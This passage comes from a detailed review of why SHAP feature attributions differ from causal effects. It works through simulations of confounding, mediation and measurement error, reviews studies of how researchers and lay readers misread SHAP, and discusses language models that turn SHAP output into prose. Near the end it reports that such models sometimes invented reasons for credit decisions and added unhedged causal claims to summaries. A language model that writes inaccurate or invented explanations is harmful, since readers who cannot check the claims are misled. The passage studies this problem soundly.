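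Dillon and colleagues show several sources of error at work in one simulation, in which a company wants to know why customers renew a subscription. They generated 10,000 customers and trained XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program, to predict renewal from eight features. They withheld two other variables from the model: how much a customer needs the product, and how many bugs the customer encountered. Multiplying out the coefficients in their code gives the log odds of renewal as

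$$\begin{aligned} &1.26\,\text{need} + 0.56\,\text{usage} + 0.70\,\text{economy} + 0.35\,\text{discount} \\ &+ 0.035\,\text{calls} + 0.105\,\text{interactions} - 0.0175\,\text{bugs encountered} \\ &+ \frac{0.7}{0.25 + \text{time since upgrade}/4} + 0 \times \text{ad spend} - 2.8 + \text{noise} \end{aligned}$$

The discount, ad spend and the number of bugs reported had the three longest bars in the SHAP plot. In this simulation, ad spend and reporting bugs have no effect on renewal, and the discount has a small effect in the opposite direction to the pattern in the SHAP values. The SHAP values did match the true effect of the economy, which is independent of the other features and of the hidden variables.

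| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal | Source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Hidden confounding |
| Discount | Negative | Small and positive | Hidden confounding |
| Ad spend | Positive | None | Observed confounding and redundancy |
| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | Mediation |

Hidden confounding can make a feature's attribution differ from its causal effect. In the simulation, the sales team offers the biggest discounts to customers who seem least interested. By the simulation's equations, customers whose discount is 10 percentage points larger have a product need about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower on average. That difference lowers the log odds of renewal by about 0.8, while the extra discount itself raises them by only 0.035. Since product need is not among the features, a large discount signals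 low need and reduces the predicted chance of renewal. The prediction is sensible, but a manager who cut discounts because of it would lose customers.

Bug reports are misleading in the opposite direction. Customers report a fraction of the bugs they encounter, and that fraction rises with their need for the product, so customers who file many reports are likely to need it. Each bug encountered lowers the log odds of renewal by 0.0175, but one extra standard deviation of need raises them by about 1.26, so overall, customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew.

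A better algorithm or data on more customers would not remove these errors, because even a perfect predictor given these eight features would use discounts and bug reports as signs of product need.

**Observed confounding and redundancy.** The company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product a lot or upgraded recently. Ad spend is roughly 0.95 times monthly usage, plus 1 or 2 for a recent upgrade, so the customers with ad spend above 1 are exactly the tenth who upgraded most recently. Their upgrades add at least 0.9 to their log odds of renewal, compared with about 0.25 for a customer in the middle of the range.

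Usage and time since the last upgrade are both features, so ad spend has no hidden confounders here. But ad spend combines much of their information in a single number. Dillon and colleagues explain that because XGBoost favours simple models, it can use ad spend in place of the features that actually affect renewal.

Ad spend adds nothing to the prediction once usage and the last upgrade are known, so a perfect predictor would not use it, and ad spend's marginal SHAP values would be zero. The error arises because the algorithm had to select among overlapping features. Conditional SHAP, however, would give ad spend nonzero values with the perfect predictor too.

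This mistake may be the most dangerous of the four because the claim that advertising works is too plausible to make anyone check the analysis, unlike the claim that bugs make customers loyal. Dillon and colleagues got the right answer from the same data with a causal method that adjusts for the confounders.

An example by Ma and Tourani shows that a confounded feature can get a larger attribution than the real causes, even without any fitting error. Three independent variables contribute equally to an outcome. A fourth variable is the sum of those three plus its own noise, so it shares all its causes with the outcome but neither affects the outcome nor results from it. Ma and Tourani used Shapley's formula to divide up the explained variance, refitting the model for every subset of features. The fourth variable got 0.255, and each real cause got 0.165. On its own, the fourth variable explains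 56% of the variance, while each cause explains 25%, so it adds more than a real cause does when the model has few other features. Marginal SHAP applied to the best predictor would give the fourth variable zero attribution, because that predictor is the sum of the three causes.

**Mediation.** Each sales call raises the log odds of renewal by about 0.27 in total. Of this, 0.035 is the direct effect, 0.105 comes from the additional interaction with the customer, and about 0.126 comes from the customer's increased need for the product. The number of interactions is also a feature, and it equals the number of calls for about four in five customers. XGBoost assigned most of the shared effect to interactions, so the SHAP values for sales calls were too small. When Dillon and colleagues fitted a model with sales calls as the only feature, the SHAP plot agreed better with the true effect.

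An upstream cause can also get more credit than the direct causes. In another example by Ma and Tourani, a variable with four categories affects two yes-or-no variables, and the outcome depends mainly on whether those two agree. Predictions from either of the two alone are correct about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while predictions from the upstream variable alone are correct about 82% of the time. When Ma and Tourani divided up the gain in accuracy, the upstream variable got 0.219 and the two direct causes got 0.090 each. So with this kind of value function, the size of a cause's share of the credit does not show whether it is direct or indirect.

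Ad spend and sales calls also need opposite remedies. A researcher must keep usage and the last upgrade in the model to estimate the effect of ad spend, but must take interactions out to estimate the total effect of sales calls. In both cases, the researcher sees only that some features overlap heavily. Choosing the right remedy requires knowing which feature affects which, and SHAP does not show this.

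### Features that the outcome causes

Dillon and colleagues suggest that when a researcher is unsure whether to control for a feature, including it is generally safer. They argue that leaving out a confounder tends to produce false effects, whereas including a mediator tends to hide or split up real ones. This advice fails when the outcome affects the feature.

Suppose that stress raises depression, and depression raises the number of sick days a person takes, but sick days do not affect depression. All three variables are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the slopes are 0.5 from stress to depression and 0.9 from depression to sick days. With stress as the only feature, the best predictor of depression is 0.5 × stress, and its slope is the true effect. If the researcher adds sick days, the best predictor becomes

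$$0.12 \times \text{stress} + 0.85 \times \text{sick days}$$

Under marginal SHAP, the bar for sick days is now seven times as long as the bar for stress. The model has become much more accurate, but its SHAP values have become a worse guide to what causes depression. They give most of the credit to sick days, which have no effect on depression, and the slope for stress has fallen to about a quarter of the true effect.

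Consequences of an outcome are often among its best predictors, as in the simulation by Vowels. Recording features before the outcome rules out the simplest cases of this, but an illness can affect a person long before anyone diagnoses it. Undiagnosed cancer can cause weight loss, so a model might use weight loss to predict a later cancer diagnosis even if losing weight does not cause cancer.

### Five small patterns

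Seth Flaxman and colleagues, who wrote *FADO*, measured how well SHAP values track true effects when the process is known. They standardised the features and defined the effect of feature $i$ as

$$\tau_i = \frac{E[Y \mid do(X_i = +1)] - E[Y \mid do(X_i = -1)]}{\text{standard deviation of } Y}$$

They introduced a method, also called FADO, for estimating these effects. It is a neural network trained on simulated datasets whose true effects are known. Given a new table of data, it estimates every feature's effect at once, without a causal graph.

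Their first test used five simple causal patterns, with 50 random versions of each. The table shows the average results for selected features. The correlation column shows each feature's plain correlation with the outcome, doubled to put it on the same scale as the true effect.

| Pattern | Feature | True effect | Correlation | Linear regression | SHAP | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 \to Y$ | $X_1$ | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
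| $X_1 \leftarrow Z \to Y$ | $X_1$ | 0 | 1.15 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| $X_1 \to X_2 \to Y$ | $X_1$ | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| $X_1 \to X_2 \to Y$ | $X_2$ | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| $Y \to X_1$ | $X_1$ | 0 | 1.36 | 1.37 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| $X_1 \to C \leftarrow Y$ | $C$ | 0 | 1.11 | 1.64 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The SHAP column and the true effects appear to be on different scales. Flaxman and colleagues used the path-dependent version of SHAP for tree models, divided the result by the standard deviation of the outcome, and gave each feature the sign of its plain correlation with the outcome. Their figures are consistent with the mean absolute SHAP value. For a linear effect, that mean is the slope times about 0.8 standard deviations of the feature, whereas the true effect compares two settings 2 standard deviations apart. Even if SHAP recovered the effects perfectly, its values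 would therefore be only about 0.4 times the true effects. For the direct cause in the first row, this gives 0.4 × 1.33 = 0.53, close to the reported 0.52.

So the useful comparisons are between rows. SHAP gave 0.52 to both a direct cause of the outcome and a consequence of it. In the second and third rows, which repeat the fork and the chain, it gave $X_1$ 0.07 in the fork, where $X_1$ had no effect, and 0.08 in the chain, where its effect was 1.08. SHAP did well on the fork, where the confounder $Z$ was one of the features, but badly on the chain. Plain correlation did badly on the fork and well on the chain.

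In the last pattern, linear regression gives the collider $C$ an even larger value than plain correlation does, because $X_1$ acts as a suppressor.

FADO assigned almost no attribution to the features without an effect. But it recovered only about 50–70% of the real effects, so it identified causes better than it measured their effects.

### Five hundred processes at a time

Real processes can contain all of these patterns at once, so Flaxman and colleagues generated 500 random processes in each of eight settings, with 512 cases per dataset. They then calculated the correlation between each method's estimates and the true effects. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates were exactly proportional to the effects, apart from a constant shift.

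| Setting | Plain correlation | Linear regression | SHAP | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise, 5 features | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Linear, other noise, 5 features | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Linear, other noise, 8 features | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Linear, other noise, 13 features | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| Polynomial relationships | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
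| Random neural networks | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Hidden confounder | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Mixed types of feature | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

SHAP scored between 0.34 and 0.64. At a score of 0.5, a linear fit to the SHAP values would account for a quarter of the variation in true effects, so the values do contain some information about causes. But on average, SHAP never ranked causes better than simply correlating each feature with the outcome, and it matched correlation only when random neural networks generated the data.

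The five patterns suggest that this happens because plain correlation reflects an upstream cause's whole effect, while a predictive model tends to rely on the last variable before the outcome. This is also consistent with the fall in SHAP's score from 0.51 to 0.34 as the number of features rose from 5 to 13, since larger processes can contain more mediators and consequences. However, the comparison depends on the mix of processes. If every process were a fork with a measured confounder, SHAP would easily beat plain correlation.

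Using plain correlation to set the sign of the SHAP values may have helped SHAP, because in these processes plain correlation tracked the true effects better than regression coefficients did. But it also meant that SHAP values would have the wrong sign whenever the correlation did.

LiNGAM is an algorithm that uses the shape of the noise to work out the direction of the arrows. When the noise was not normally distributed, it scored 1.00 (second row of the table), so the data contained nearly all the information needed to recover the effects. SHAP scored only 0.51 in the same setting. With normal noise, LiNGAM's score fell to 0.39, below SHAP's 0.52, which shows how much LiNGAM depends on the noise not being normal.

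FADO's high scores come from tests that favoured it, because they used processes from the same families as its training data. It did less well on a real device, a light tunnel whose lamps and other components experimenters can set one at a time. FADO estimated an effect of 0.92 for an infrared sensor that only records light and has no effect on the outcome, which was more than it estimated for any real cause. According to the paper's text, SHAP ranked this sensor first, but the results table puts it third.

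### An e-mail trial with a leaked outcome

Flaxman and colleagues also used data from a marketing trial in which a retailer e-mailed randomly chosen customers an advertisement for men's merchandise and sent others nothing. The outcome was whether a customer then visited the website. Because the retailer chose the recipients at random, the trial gives a trustworthy estimate of the e-mail's effect, about 0.22 on the same scale as above.

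They added an outcome leak, which is a column equal to the outcome plus random noise. A dataset can contain such a leak by accident, for example if someone includes a variable recorded after the outcome. They also added three columns of pure noise and one column correlated with the e-mail.

The model separated visitors from non-visitors almost perfectly when its features included the leaked column. That column had a SHAP score of 3.67, and the next highest score was 0.13. The e-mail, the only feature whose effect the trial had established, scored 0.09, the same as one of the noise columns.

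FADO made a similar mistake, estimating an effect of 1.03 for the leaked column, whose true effect is zero, and −0.01 for the e-mail. DR-Learner, another method for estimating treatment effects, gave 1.08 and 0.03 when applied to each feature in turn. In further tests with real features and simulated outcomes, FADO's average estimates for leaked columns ranged from 0.35 to 1.12. These were well below the values of over 1.9 from plain correlation, but still far from zero.

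FADO did better on 124 other randomised trials without added columns, where its estimates for the treatment had a correlation of 0.85 with the tr
ials' results. This is weaker support than it may seem, because each trial's result was the difference in average outcomes between the treated and untreated groups, which anyone can calculate from the same table once they know which column is the treatment.

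In the e-mail trial, someone who knew how the leaked column was made could have deleted it before fitting a model. SHAP and FADO could use only the table, which did not record that the column came from the outcome.

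## How often are SHAP values read as findings about the world?

Business researchers often read SHAP values as findings about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and judged that 63 (42%) drew conclusions about the data. LIME, another attribution method, fits a simple linear model to a complex model's outputs near the case being explained. The review doesn't cover psychology or medicine, where the share could be quite different.

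### How the review classified papers

Ragodos and colleagues searched for papers from 2018 onwards that cited SHAP or LIME. They used Web of Science, the journals of INFORMS (a society for operations research) and SSRN (a site for papers that journals have not yet published). They found over 700 papers, but many only mentioned the methods in passing, so they went through them one at a time until they had 150 that had applied at least one. SHAP appeared in 91% of these and LIME in 14%, including 5% that used both.

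For each paper, they first looked for evidence that its authors understood SHAP and LIME as explanations of a model's output. If they found none, they recorded any wording that made claims beyond the model. They then sorted the papers into three groups. "Controversial" papers clearly used the explanations to learn about relationships in the data, "ambiguous" papers used wording that readers could take that way, and "proper" papers interpreted the explanations only as descriptions of the model. The 42% is the controversial group, and the ambiguous group made up another 15%.

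Most of the controversial papers claimed that a feature raises or lowers the outcome, that one feature matters more to the outcome than another, or that certain features matter most. Some also advised policymakers to increase the features with high SHAP values. One recommended combining a machine learning model with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

The 42% is not the share of papers that made causal claims, because a paper that claimed only an association would also count. Ragodos and colleagues asked whether a paper drew conclusions about marginal effects, meaning how the outcome varies with a feature, and they treat these as descriptive unless further assumptions hold. The coding also left room for judgement. One of the review's examples of a ranking claim refers to the importance of features "in predicting" the outcome, which could fairly describe a model. The account of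 the coding mentions no second coder or rate of agreement. Even if the 150 papers were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way.

Ragodos and colleagues note that 76% of the controversial papers came from top journals, but so did 73% of all the papers they examined. About 44% of the papers in top journals were therefore controversial, compared with 37% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also describe the practice as a growing trend, but their yearly figures show how many papers cited SHAP or LIME, not what share of them misread the results.

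Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers have used attributions to call one feature more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon," but they don't say how often this happens.

### Testing the readings on simulated loans

Ragodos and colleagues then tested whether such readings would be correct. They simulated 5,000 loan applications with ten features, where approval followed a known linear formula plus noise, and trained a neural network to predict approval. For 100 applicants, they compared the SHAP values with the features' true effects. SHAP did no better than random numbers at giving the sign of a feature's effect or at ranking the features. They also simulated 100 more datasets with 3 to 100 features. In those with more than 20, SHAP values generally had the right sign less than half the time.

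The sign test can't show whether SHAP values contain information about direction. Even in a linear model, a feature with a positive slope gets negative SHAP values for every case below the feature's average, which is half the cases if the feature is symmetrically distributed. A perfect explanation of a perfect model would then score only 50%. This counts against the many reviewed papers that read the sign as the direction of an effect. LIME did better on the test, partly because its coefficients estimate slopes.

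The ranking test has a similar weakness because it ranks the features for one applicant at a time. A feature with a large slope gets a small SHAP value whenever the applicant is close to average on it. Published papers often rank features by averaged SHAP values instead. Every feature had the same spread in the 100 datasets, so those averages would have ranked the features correctly for a linear model with the correct slopes.

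A fairer test converts the SHAP values into slopes by dividing each one by the feature's distance from its mean. When Ragodos and colleagues did this for the loan data, the average rank correlation with the true effects rose from near 0 to about 0.6. The signs became more accurate for several features but less accurate for being married and having a cosigner. In the simulation, married applicants were more likely to have a cosigner.

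The remaining errors probably came mostly from the neural network, which had not learned the true formula. For example, one married applicant got a negative SHAP value for being married, although marriage raised the chance of approval. Being married put him above the average on that yes-or-no feature, so a linear model with the correct slope would have given him a positive value. Results improved when the network predicted better or the features were independent, but some errors remained even when the network separated approved from rejected applicants almost perfectly.

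The paper is also unclear about what the right answer is for related features. Its main text counts the total effect of features that depend on other features, while a footnote counts the total effect of features that influence others. Only the footnote's version would include the part of marriage's effect that runs through having a cosigner.

Ragodos and colleagues also tried their correction on real home loan applications, together with a simpler network. The signs of the resulting SHAP values agreed significantly better with those of the coefficients in a published logistic regression for ten of its twelve features. This shows that corrected SHAP values can resemble regression coefficients, but the regression is itself only an estimate from observational data, so neither necessarily gives the true effects.

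### Causal language in social science generally

Overstatement is also common in research that doesn't use SHAP. In August 2026, Calvin Isch, Duncan Watts and colleagues published a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* of 194,631 social science articles that used only cross-sectional data, which record each case once. Such data can rarely establish causes without further assumptions. According to the news site Silicon Canals, 46.3% of the articles used causal language about their own results in the title or abstract. The rate was near 20% from 1980 to 2000 and had passed 60% by 2024, when it was 84% in business research and 55% in psychology.

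A language model classified the articles after training on labels from GPT-4o, which the researchers had checked against expert coders. GPT-4o missed some causal language but rarely flagged it wrongly, so the true rate may be slightly higher. However, the collection included some articles that did not belong. Two of the researchers checked a sample from prestigious journals and found that only 68% were strictly cross-sectional. Abstracts can also differ from the full papers. The team matched individual claims in the full text to the abstract in 100 articles and found that 26.8% of the claims overstated causality.

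The 42% and the 46.3% are close, but they measure different things. Ragodos and colleagues counted papers that used SHAP or LIME to draw any conclusion about the data, including an association, while Isch and colleagues counted causal wording in abstracts, whatever method the paper used. The high rate in business research suggests another explanation for the misreadings of SHAP. Authors who would have written causal conclusions from a regression table may be doing the same with a SHAP plot. Neither study compared papers that use SHAP with papers that use regression on similar data and questions, which would be needed to find out whether SHAP makes such conclusions more common.

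### What readers conclude from an explanation

Readers of a prediction often want a causal answer. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, note that a patient with a high predicted risk of heart disease will want to know why and what to do about it. SHAP output can look like an answer to both questions. In their simulation of hospital patients, being prescribed insulin was the strongest predictor of kidney disease, because diabetes led to both and was not one of the model's features. A patient who stopped taking insulin for that reason would not protect their kidneys and could be seriously harmed.

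The most direct evidence that explanations change causal beliefs comes from Tešić and Hahn (2022), *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. They tested counterfactual explanations, not SHAP. A counterfactual explanation states how the prediction would have differed if a feature had been different. Participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group only considered nine factors, such as a degree, an office plant and expensive haircuts. A second group also learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group saw the prediction and an explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

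Participants rated how well each factor predicted salary and whether they would recommend that Tom change it to try to earn more. In the first experiment, with 93 people, the explanations raised the recommendation ratings compared with both other groups, but didn't raise the ratings of predictive power compared with the group that saw only the prediction. The explanations seem to have changed what people thought would happen if Tom acted, not just how informative they thought the factors were. The effect was small, and it didn't appear for a degree or for working in the public or private sector, which people already considered good ways to raise a salary.

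A second experiment, with 271 people, repeated this result. It also tested a warning that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations were about those correlations and not about what causes higher salaries. With the warning, recommendation ratings fell to about the same level as among people who had seen no explanation.

Isch and colleagues got less encouraging results from warnings. Silicon Canals reports that they gave 1,105 American graduates real abstracts with causal wording, rewritten versions, or the originals with added warnings. A note that the study could not establish causality made readers less likely to agree that the study provided causal evidence. But 64.2% of readers who saw the note still summarised the study in causal terms, compared with 71.3% of those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rewriting the abstract in terms of associations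 worked better, although 49.6% of readers still wrote a causal summary.

The question most like Tešić and Hahn's recommendation question was whether changing one variable would change the outcome. None of the changes to the abstracts detectably affected people's answers to it. One possible reason is that reading an abstract had only slightly shifted those answers, so a warning had little to undo. The counterfactual explanations, by contrast, told people that an office plant would have changed the prediction, which few would have expected.

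It is unclear which result would carry over to SHAP. A SHAP bar doesn't show what would happen if a feature changed, so it may suggest an effect less strongly than a counterfactual does. But a reader can easily infer one. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports a user study in which four participants took the sign and size of a feature's contribution as showing which way to change the feature. Their mistake was about the prediction, but someone who then acted on it would also be assuming that the real outcome would change with the prediction.

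Expertise may not prevent people from misreading SHAP values. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about their use of SHAP and another interpretability tool. They found that participants trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the plots showed. This is evidence about how well people understand explanations of a model, but it doesn't show how often they draw causal conclusions.

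*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* instead measured decisions in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Participants saw either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley values. None of the versions made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made people more confident. The study did not cover what participants thought caused fraud. An experiment like Tešić and Hahn's with SHAP plots and questions about causes as well as predictions would fill much of this gap.

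### When a language model writes the explanation

Many readers may now meet SHAP values in prose, because developers use language models to turn the numbers into narratives. Tests of these narratives usually check whether they match the SHAP output. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), for example, describes a system that extracts each feature's rank, value and sign of contribution from the narrative, compares them with the original table and sends corrections back to the model.

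A narrative could pass all three checks, on rank, sign and value, and still contain an unsupported causal claim. In the earlier sleep example, a model might write that the man's weight was the most important feature and lowered his predicted sleep, because extra weight narrows the airway. The explanation about the airway would not come from SHAP.

*How good is my story?* (2024) treats such additions separately, as assumptions that one cannot check against the SHAP table. It explores measures such as perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns text a high probability. This could help detect odd statements, but a familiar causal story can have low perplexity and still be wrong for the data.

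Language models bring their own assumptions to SHAP output. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested several models and found that each stated at least 90% of feature values correctly on every dataset. They were less reliable about the sign of contributions in a German credit dataset, where 43% of the sign errors involved three facts that sound bad for an applicant, such as having no checking account, but counted in the applicant's favour according to SHAP. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support an unfavourable decision, the models sometimes invented a reason. A reader who sees only the narrative can't tell which statements come from the SHAP values and which from the language model's assumptions about credit.

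These are errors in describing the prediction, and the study did not count claims about real causes. Work on other kinds of text suggests that such claims could be common. Isch and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 made causal claims in 99.3% of its summaries of abstracts with causal wording, and in 89.8% when the abstracts described only associations. Across five models, unhedged causal claims were more common in the summaries than in the abstracts when the prompt asked for plain language or real-world significance. A prompt that asked for caution reduced the rate to an average of 5.0%. *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, an article from the researchers' school, the Annenberg School for Communication, also warns about requests to simplify research.

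Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, developed a test closer to the one needed for SHAP narratives. They had language models write 14,922 explanations of unusual days in people's sleep, activity and mood data, and scored them for unsupported causal claims, among other faults. In some prompts, they told the models to keep their claims within the data. Researchers could score SHAP narratives the same way, ideally using simulated data with known causes, to count how often a language model adds a causal claim and how often that claim is false.

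## What can a SHAP ranking say about a psychological or mechanistic hypothesis?

A SHAP ranking can suggest a hypothesis about why people think or act as they do, and occasionally count against one. It rarely supports one hypothesis over its rivals, because most rankings would look much the same if the hypothesis were false. Psychological hypotheses are especially hard to assess this way because they concern attributes that nobody can observe directly, while the features are mostly questionnaire answers.

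### Two meanings of mechanism

By "the mechanism behind a prediction", researchers may mean the calculation inside the model or the process in people that produced the outcome. SHAP values reveal neither. They depend on the model's output for each input, regardless of how the model computes it.

Suppose two programs predict job stress from workload and lack of control, each scored as a whole number from 0 to 10. One program multiplies the two scores, and the other looks up the answer in a stored table with 121 entries. If they always return the same number, they get the same marginal SHAP values and the same conditional SHAP values. Nobody could tell from these values that the first program multiplies, let alone that workload and lack of control multiply in the minds of employees.

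The path-dependent version for tree models is an exception because its background depends on the tree's structure, as *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2023) notes. The earlier model returns 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else. Suppose half the patients have a fever, half have a cough, and 80% of those with a fever also have a cough. If the tree splits on fever first, a patient with both symptoms gets 36 for the fever and 12 for the cough. If it splits on cough first, the two values swap, even though both trees make the same predictions. These values do depend on the model's internal structure, but the order of the splits has nothing to do with the disease.

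Vowels (2020), in *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science*, distinguishes explaining a model, which means working out why it makes its predictions, from interpreting it, which means learning something about the phenomenon. Photographs of cows usually show fields and photographs of camels usually show sand, so a model can tell the animals apart largely by the background. A perfect explanation of that model would show that it relies on the sand, which isn't what makes an animal a camel.

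The two meanings are closest in cognitive science, where the model is sometimes a theory of the mind. *Insights into the mind using tools from Explainable AI* recommends SHAP as an exploratory tool for such models, which have become hard to understand. SHAP values can help a researcher see which information drives choices according to the theory, but whether people use that information is a separate question. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes this point about language models that predict human decisions. A model can accurately predict a person's choice between two gambles without identifying whether the choice came from a dislike of losses, from where their attention went or from a rule of thumb.

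### From a questionnaire score to an attribute

Suppose a model predicts how often students miss class, and their score on a social anxiety questionnaire ranks highest by SHAP. To conclude that social anxiety makes students miss class, a researcher must assume that the score is related to absence in the population, that the score measures social anxiety, that the attendance register measures absence, and that anxiety affects absence. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. Measurement failures are easy to miss because the labels on a SHAP plot usually name the attribute ("anxiety"), not the questions people answered.

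Random error in a questionnaire can move credit from a cause to something that merely accompanies it. Suppose worry is the only cause of sleep problems, which rise by one point per unit of worry. Loneliness has no effect on sleep but has a correlation of 0.8 with worry, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the researcher measures both exactly, the best predictor uses only worry, and the bars under marginal SHAP are 0.80 and 0. Now suppose the researcher measures worry with a single question, and half the variance in the answers is random error. The best predictor becomes

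$$0.26 \times \text{worry answer} + 0.59 \times \text{loneliness}$$

The bars are now 0.30 for worry and 0.47 for loneliness. Loneliness ranks first because it is now a better guide to how much people worry than their answers about worry. Surveying more people would not help, since these figures already assume an unlimited sample. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) warn of a related problem with ordinary regression in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*: typical measurement conditions can make the pattern of significant coefficients unstable and misleading.

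The number of questions also affects the ranking. Suppose low mood equals anxiety plus half of loneliness, and that anxiety and loneliness are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The researcher measures loneliness exactly, but each anxiety item records anxiety plus its own random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the marginal SHAP bars for the best predictor when the questionnaire has one anxiety item and when it has four.

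| | Each anxiety item | Anxiety items combined | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One anxiety item | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Four anxiety items | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Anxiety ranks first when one item measures it, but when four items do, loneliness ranks first and the anxiety items take the next four places. The people are the same, and the model now relies on anxiety more than before, because four items measure it better than one. The combined bar shows this by adding the four SHAP values for each person before taking absolute values. But SHAP does not help researchers decide which items belong together.

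A predictor may also partly measure the outcome itself. Depression questionnaires usually ask about sleep, so a depression score will help to predict insomnia even if mood has no influence on sleep. As the overlap between the questions increases, the score's mean absolute SHAP value rises, but it becomes weaker evidence about causes.

The choice of sample can also change the ranking, because the length of a feature's bar in a linear model is its slope multiplied by its spread. Students at the top of their class in mathematics may vary less in mathematics anxiety than other students. If so, mathematics anxiety would have a shorter bar among them, even if each unit of it did just as much harm.

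If a researcher looks for a theory only after seeing a SHAP ranking, the theory's fit to the ranking is poor evidence for it. Yarkoni and Westfall use the term "procedural overfitting" for what happens when researchers choose their analysis partly by its results. They can then mistake noise in the sample for a real pattern, much as a flexible model can fit noise. Yarkoni and Westfall cite simulations in which modest freedom, such as picking the better of two outcome measures or deciding afterwards which variables to control for, could produce false positives more than 60% of the time. An analysis with SHAP leaves at least as much freedom in the choice of model, features and cut-offs, and choosing the theory afterwards adds more.

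### School belonging among high achievers

In *Hidden low wellbeing among high-achieving students*, Hu, Lin and Tang (2026) asked what distinguishes successful students who are dissatisfied with their lives from those who are satisfied. They used PISA 2022, an international survey of 15-year-olds, and selected the top quarter of students in mathematics in each of 15 education systems. They compared 4,085 of these students who rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 4 out of 10 with 20,862 who rated it from 7 to 10.

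The researchers tried eleven types of model and chose gradient boosting with 12 features. Given one dissatisfied student and one who was not, the model assigned the higher risk to the dissatisfied student about 81% of the time. School belonging had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.53, more than twice the value for either emotion regulation (0.25) or family support (0.23).

Hu and colleagues state repeatedly that SHAP values describe contributions to predictions and that the results don't show that low belonging causes low wellbeing. They also rightly warn against using the model to screen individuals, because at the default threshold it found only 28% of the dissatisfied students. The design supports an association between belonging and answers to one question about life satisfaction, among high achievers whose answers were clearly low or clearly high.

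The researchers left out 6,451 students who answered 5 or 6, about a fifth of the high achievers, and acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the differences between the groups. School belonging's lead also depends partly on how the survey divides up school life. Relationships at school, perceived safety and bullying are separate features, with bars of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.12. Combined, their bar could reach 0.52, almost as long as the one for belonging.

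The paper draws on two theories of motivation. In Self-Determination Theory, wellbeing depends on autonomy, competence and good relationships. In Expectancy-Value Theory, achievement also has costs, such as anxiety. Hu and colleagues started with 98 candidate features, not chosen to fit either theory, and dropped 31 with too many missing answers. They sorted most of the 12 features in the final model into supports and costs, and found that supports went with satisfaction and costs with dissatisfaction. This is a weak test of the theories, because almost anyone would expect students to be happier with supportive families and less happy if other students bully them.

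Their advice to schools goes further than their evidence. They suggest that anti-bullying practices and peer inclusion may help, and that efforts to strengthen belonging may work less well if students remain anxious or have bad experiences with their peers. They ask readers to interpret this cautiously, but these are still predictions about interventions and would need support from other research.

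### What an interaction between features means

Hu and colleagues also drew networks of SHAP interactions, in which each point is a feature and each line shows the strength of an interaction. They say explicitly that these networks are neither causal nor psychological, though they look very much like maps of the mind.

A SHAP interaction measures how far the model departs from simple addition. For features $i$ and $j$, and a set $S$ of other known features, the basic quantity is

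$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

SHAP averages this over the possible sets $S$. The average is zero if the two features always contribute separately to the model's output, so it depends on the scale of that output.

Suppose a model gives a person with no risk factors log odds of −3 for some disorder, and each of two risk factors adds 2. The factors do not interact on the log-odds scale. The corresponding probabilities are 5% with neither factor, 27% with one and 73% with both, so the first factor adds 22 percentage points and the second adds 46. There is therefore a large interaction on the probability scale, even though the model and the people are the same.

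Correlated features also make it hard to distinguish an interaction between two features from a curved effect of one. If two normally distributed questionnaire scores have a correlation of 0.8, their product has a correlation of 0.88 with the square of either score, so a flexible model may learn either form.

In Hu and colleagues' study, the two networks differed most in the link between belonging and emotion regulation, which had an average strength of 0.0134 among satisfied students and 0.0272 among dissatisfied ones. They conclude that the model relied more on combinations of features to classify dissatisfied students. However, a single model produced both networks, and the two groups have different feature values. If the interaction were simply the product of the two features, each measured from its average, its strength would double for students who were about 1.4 times as far from average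 on both. That could easily be true of the dissatisfied students, who are the smaller and more unusual group. The two networks may therefore differ only because the groups have different feature values, even if belonging and emotion regulation work together in the same way in both groups.

### When one questionnaire supplies both sides

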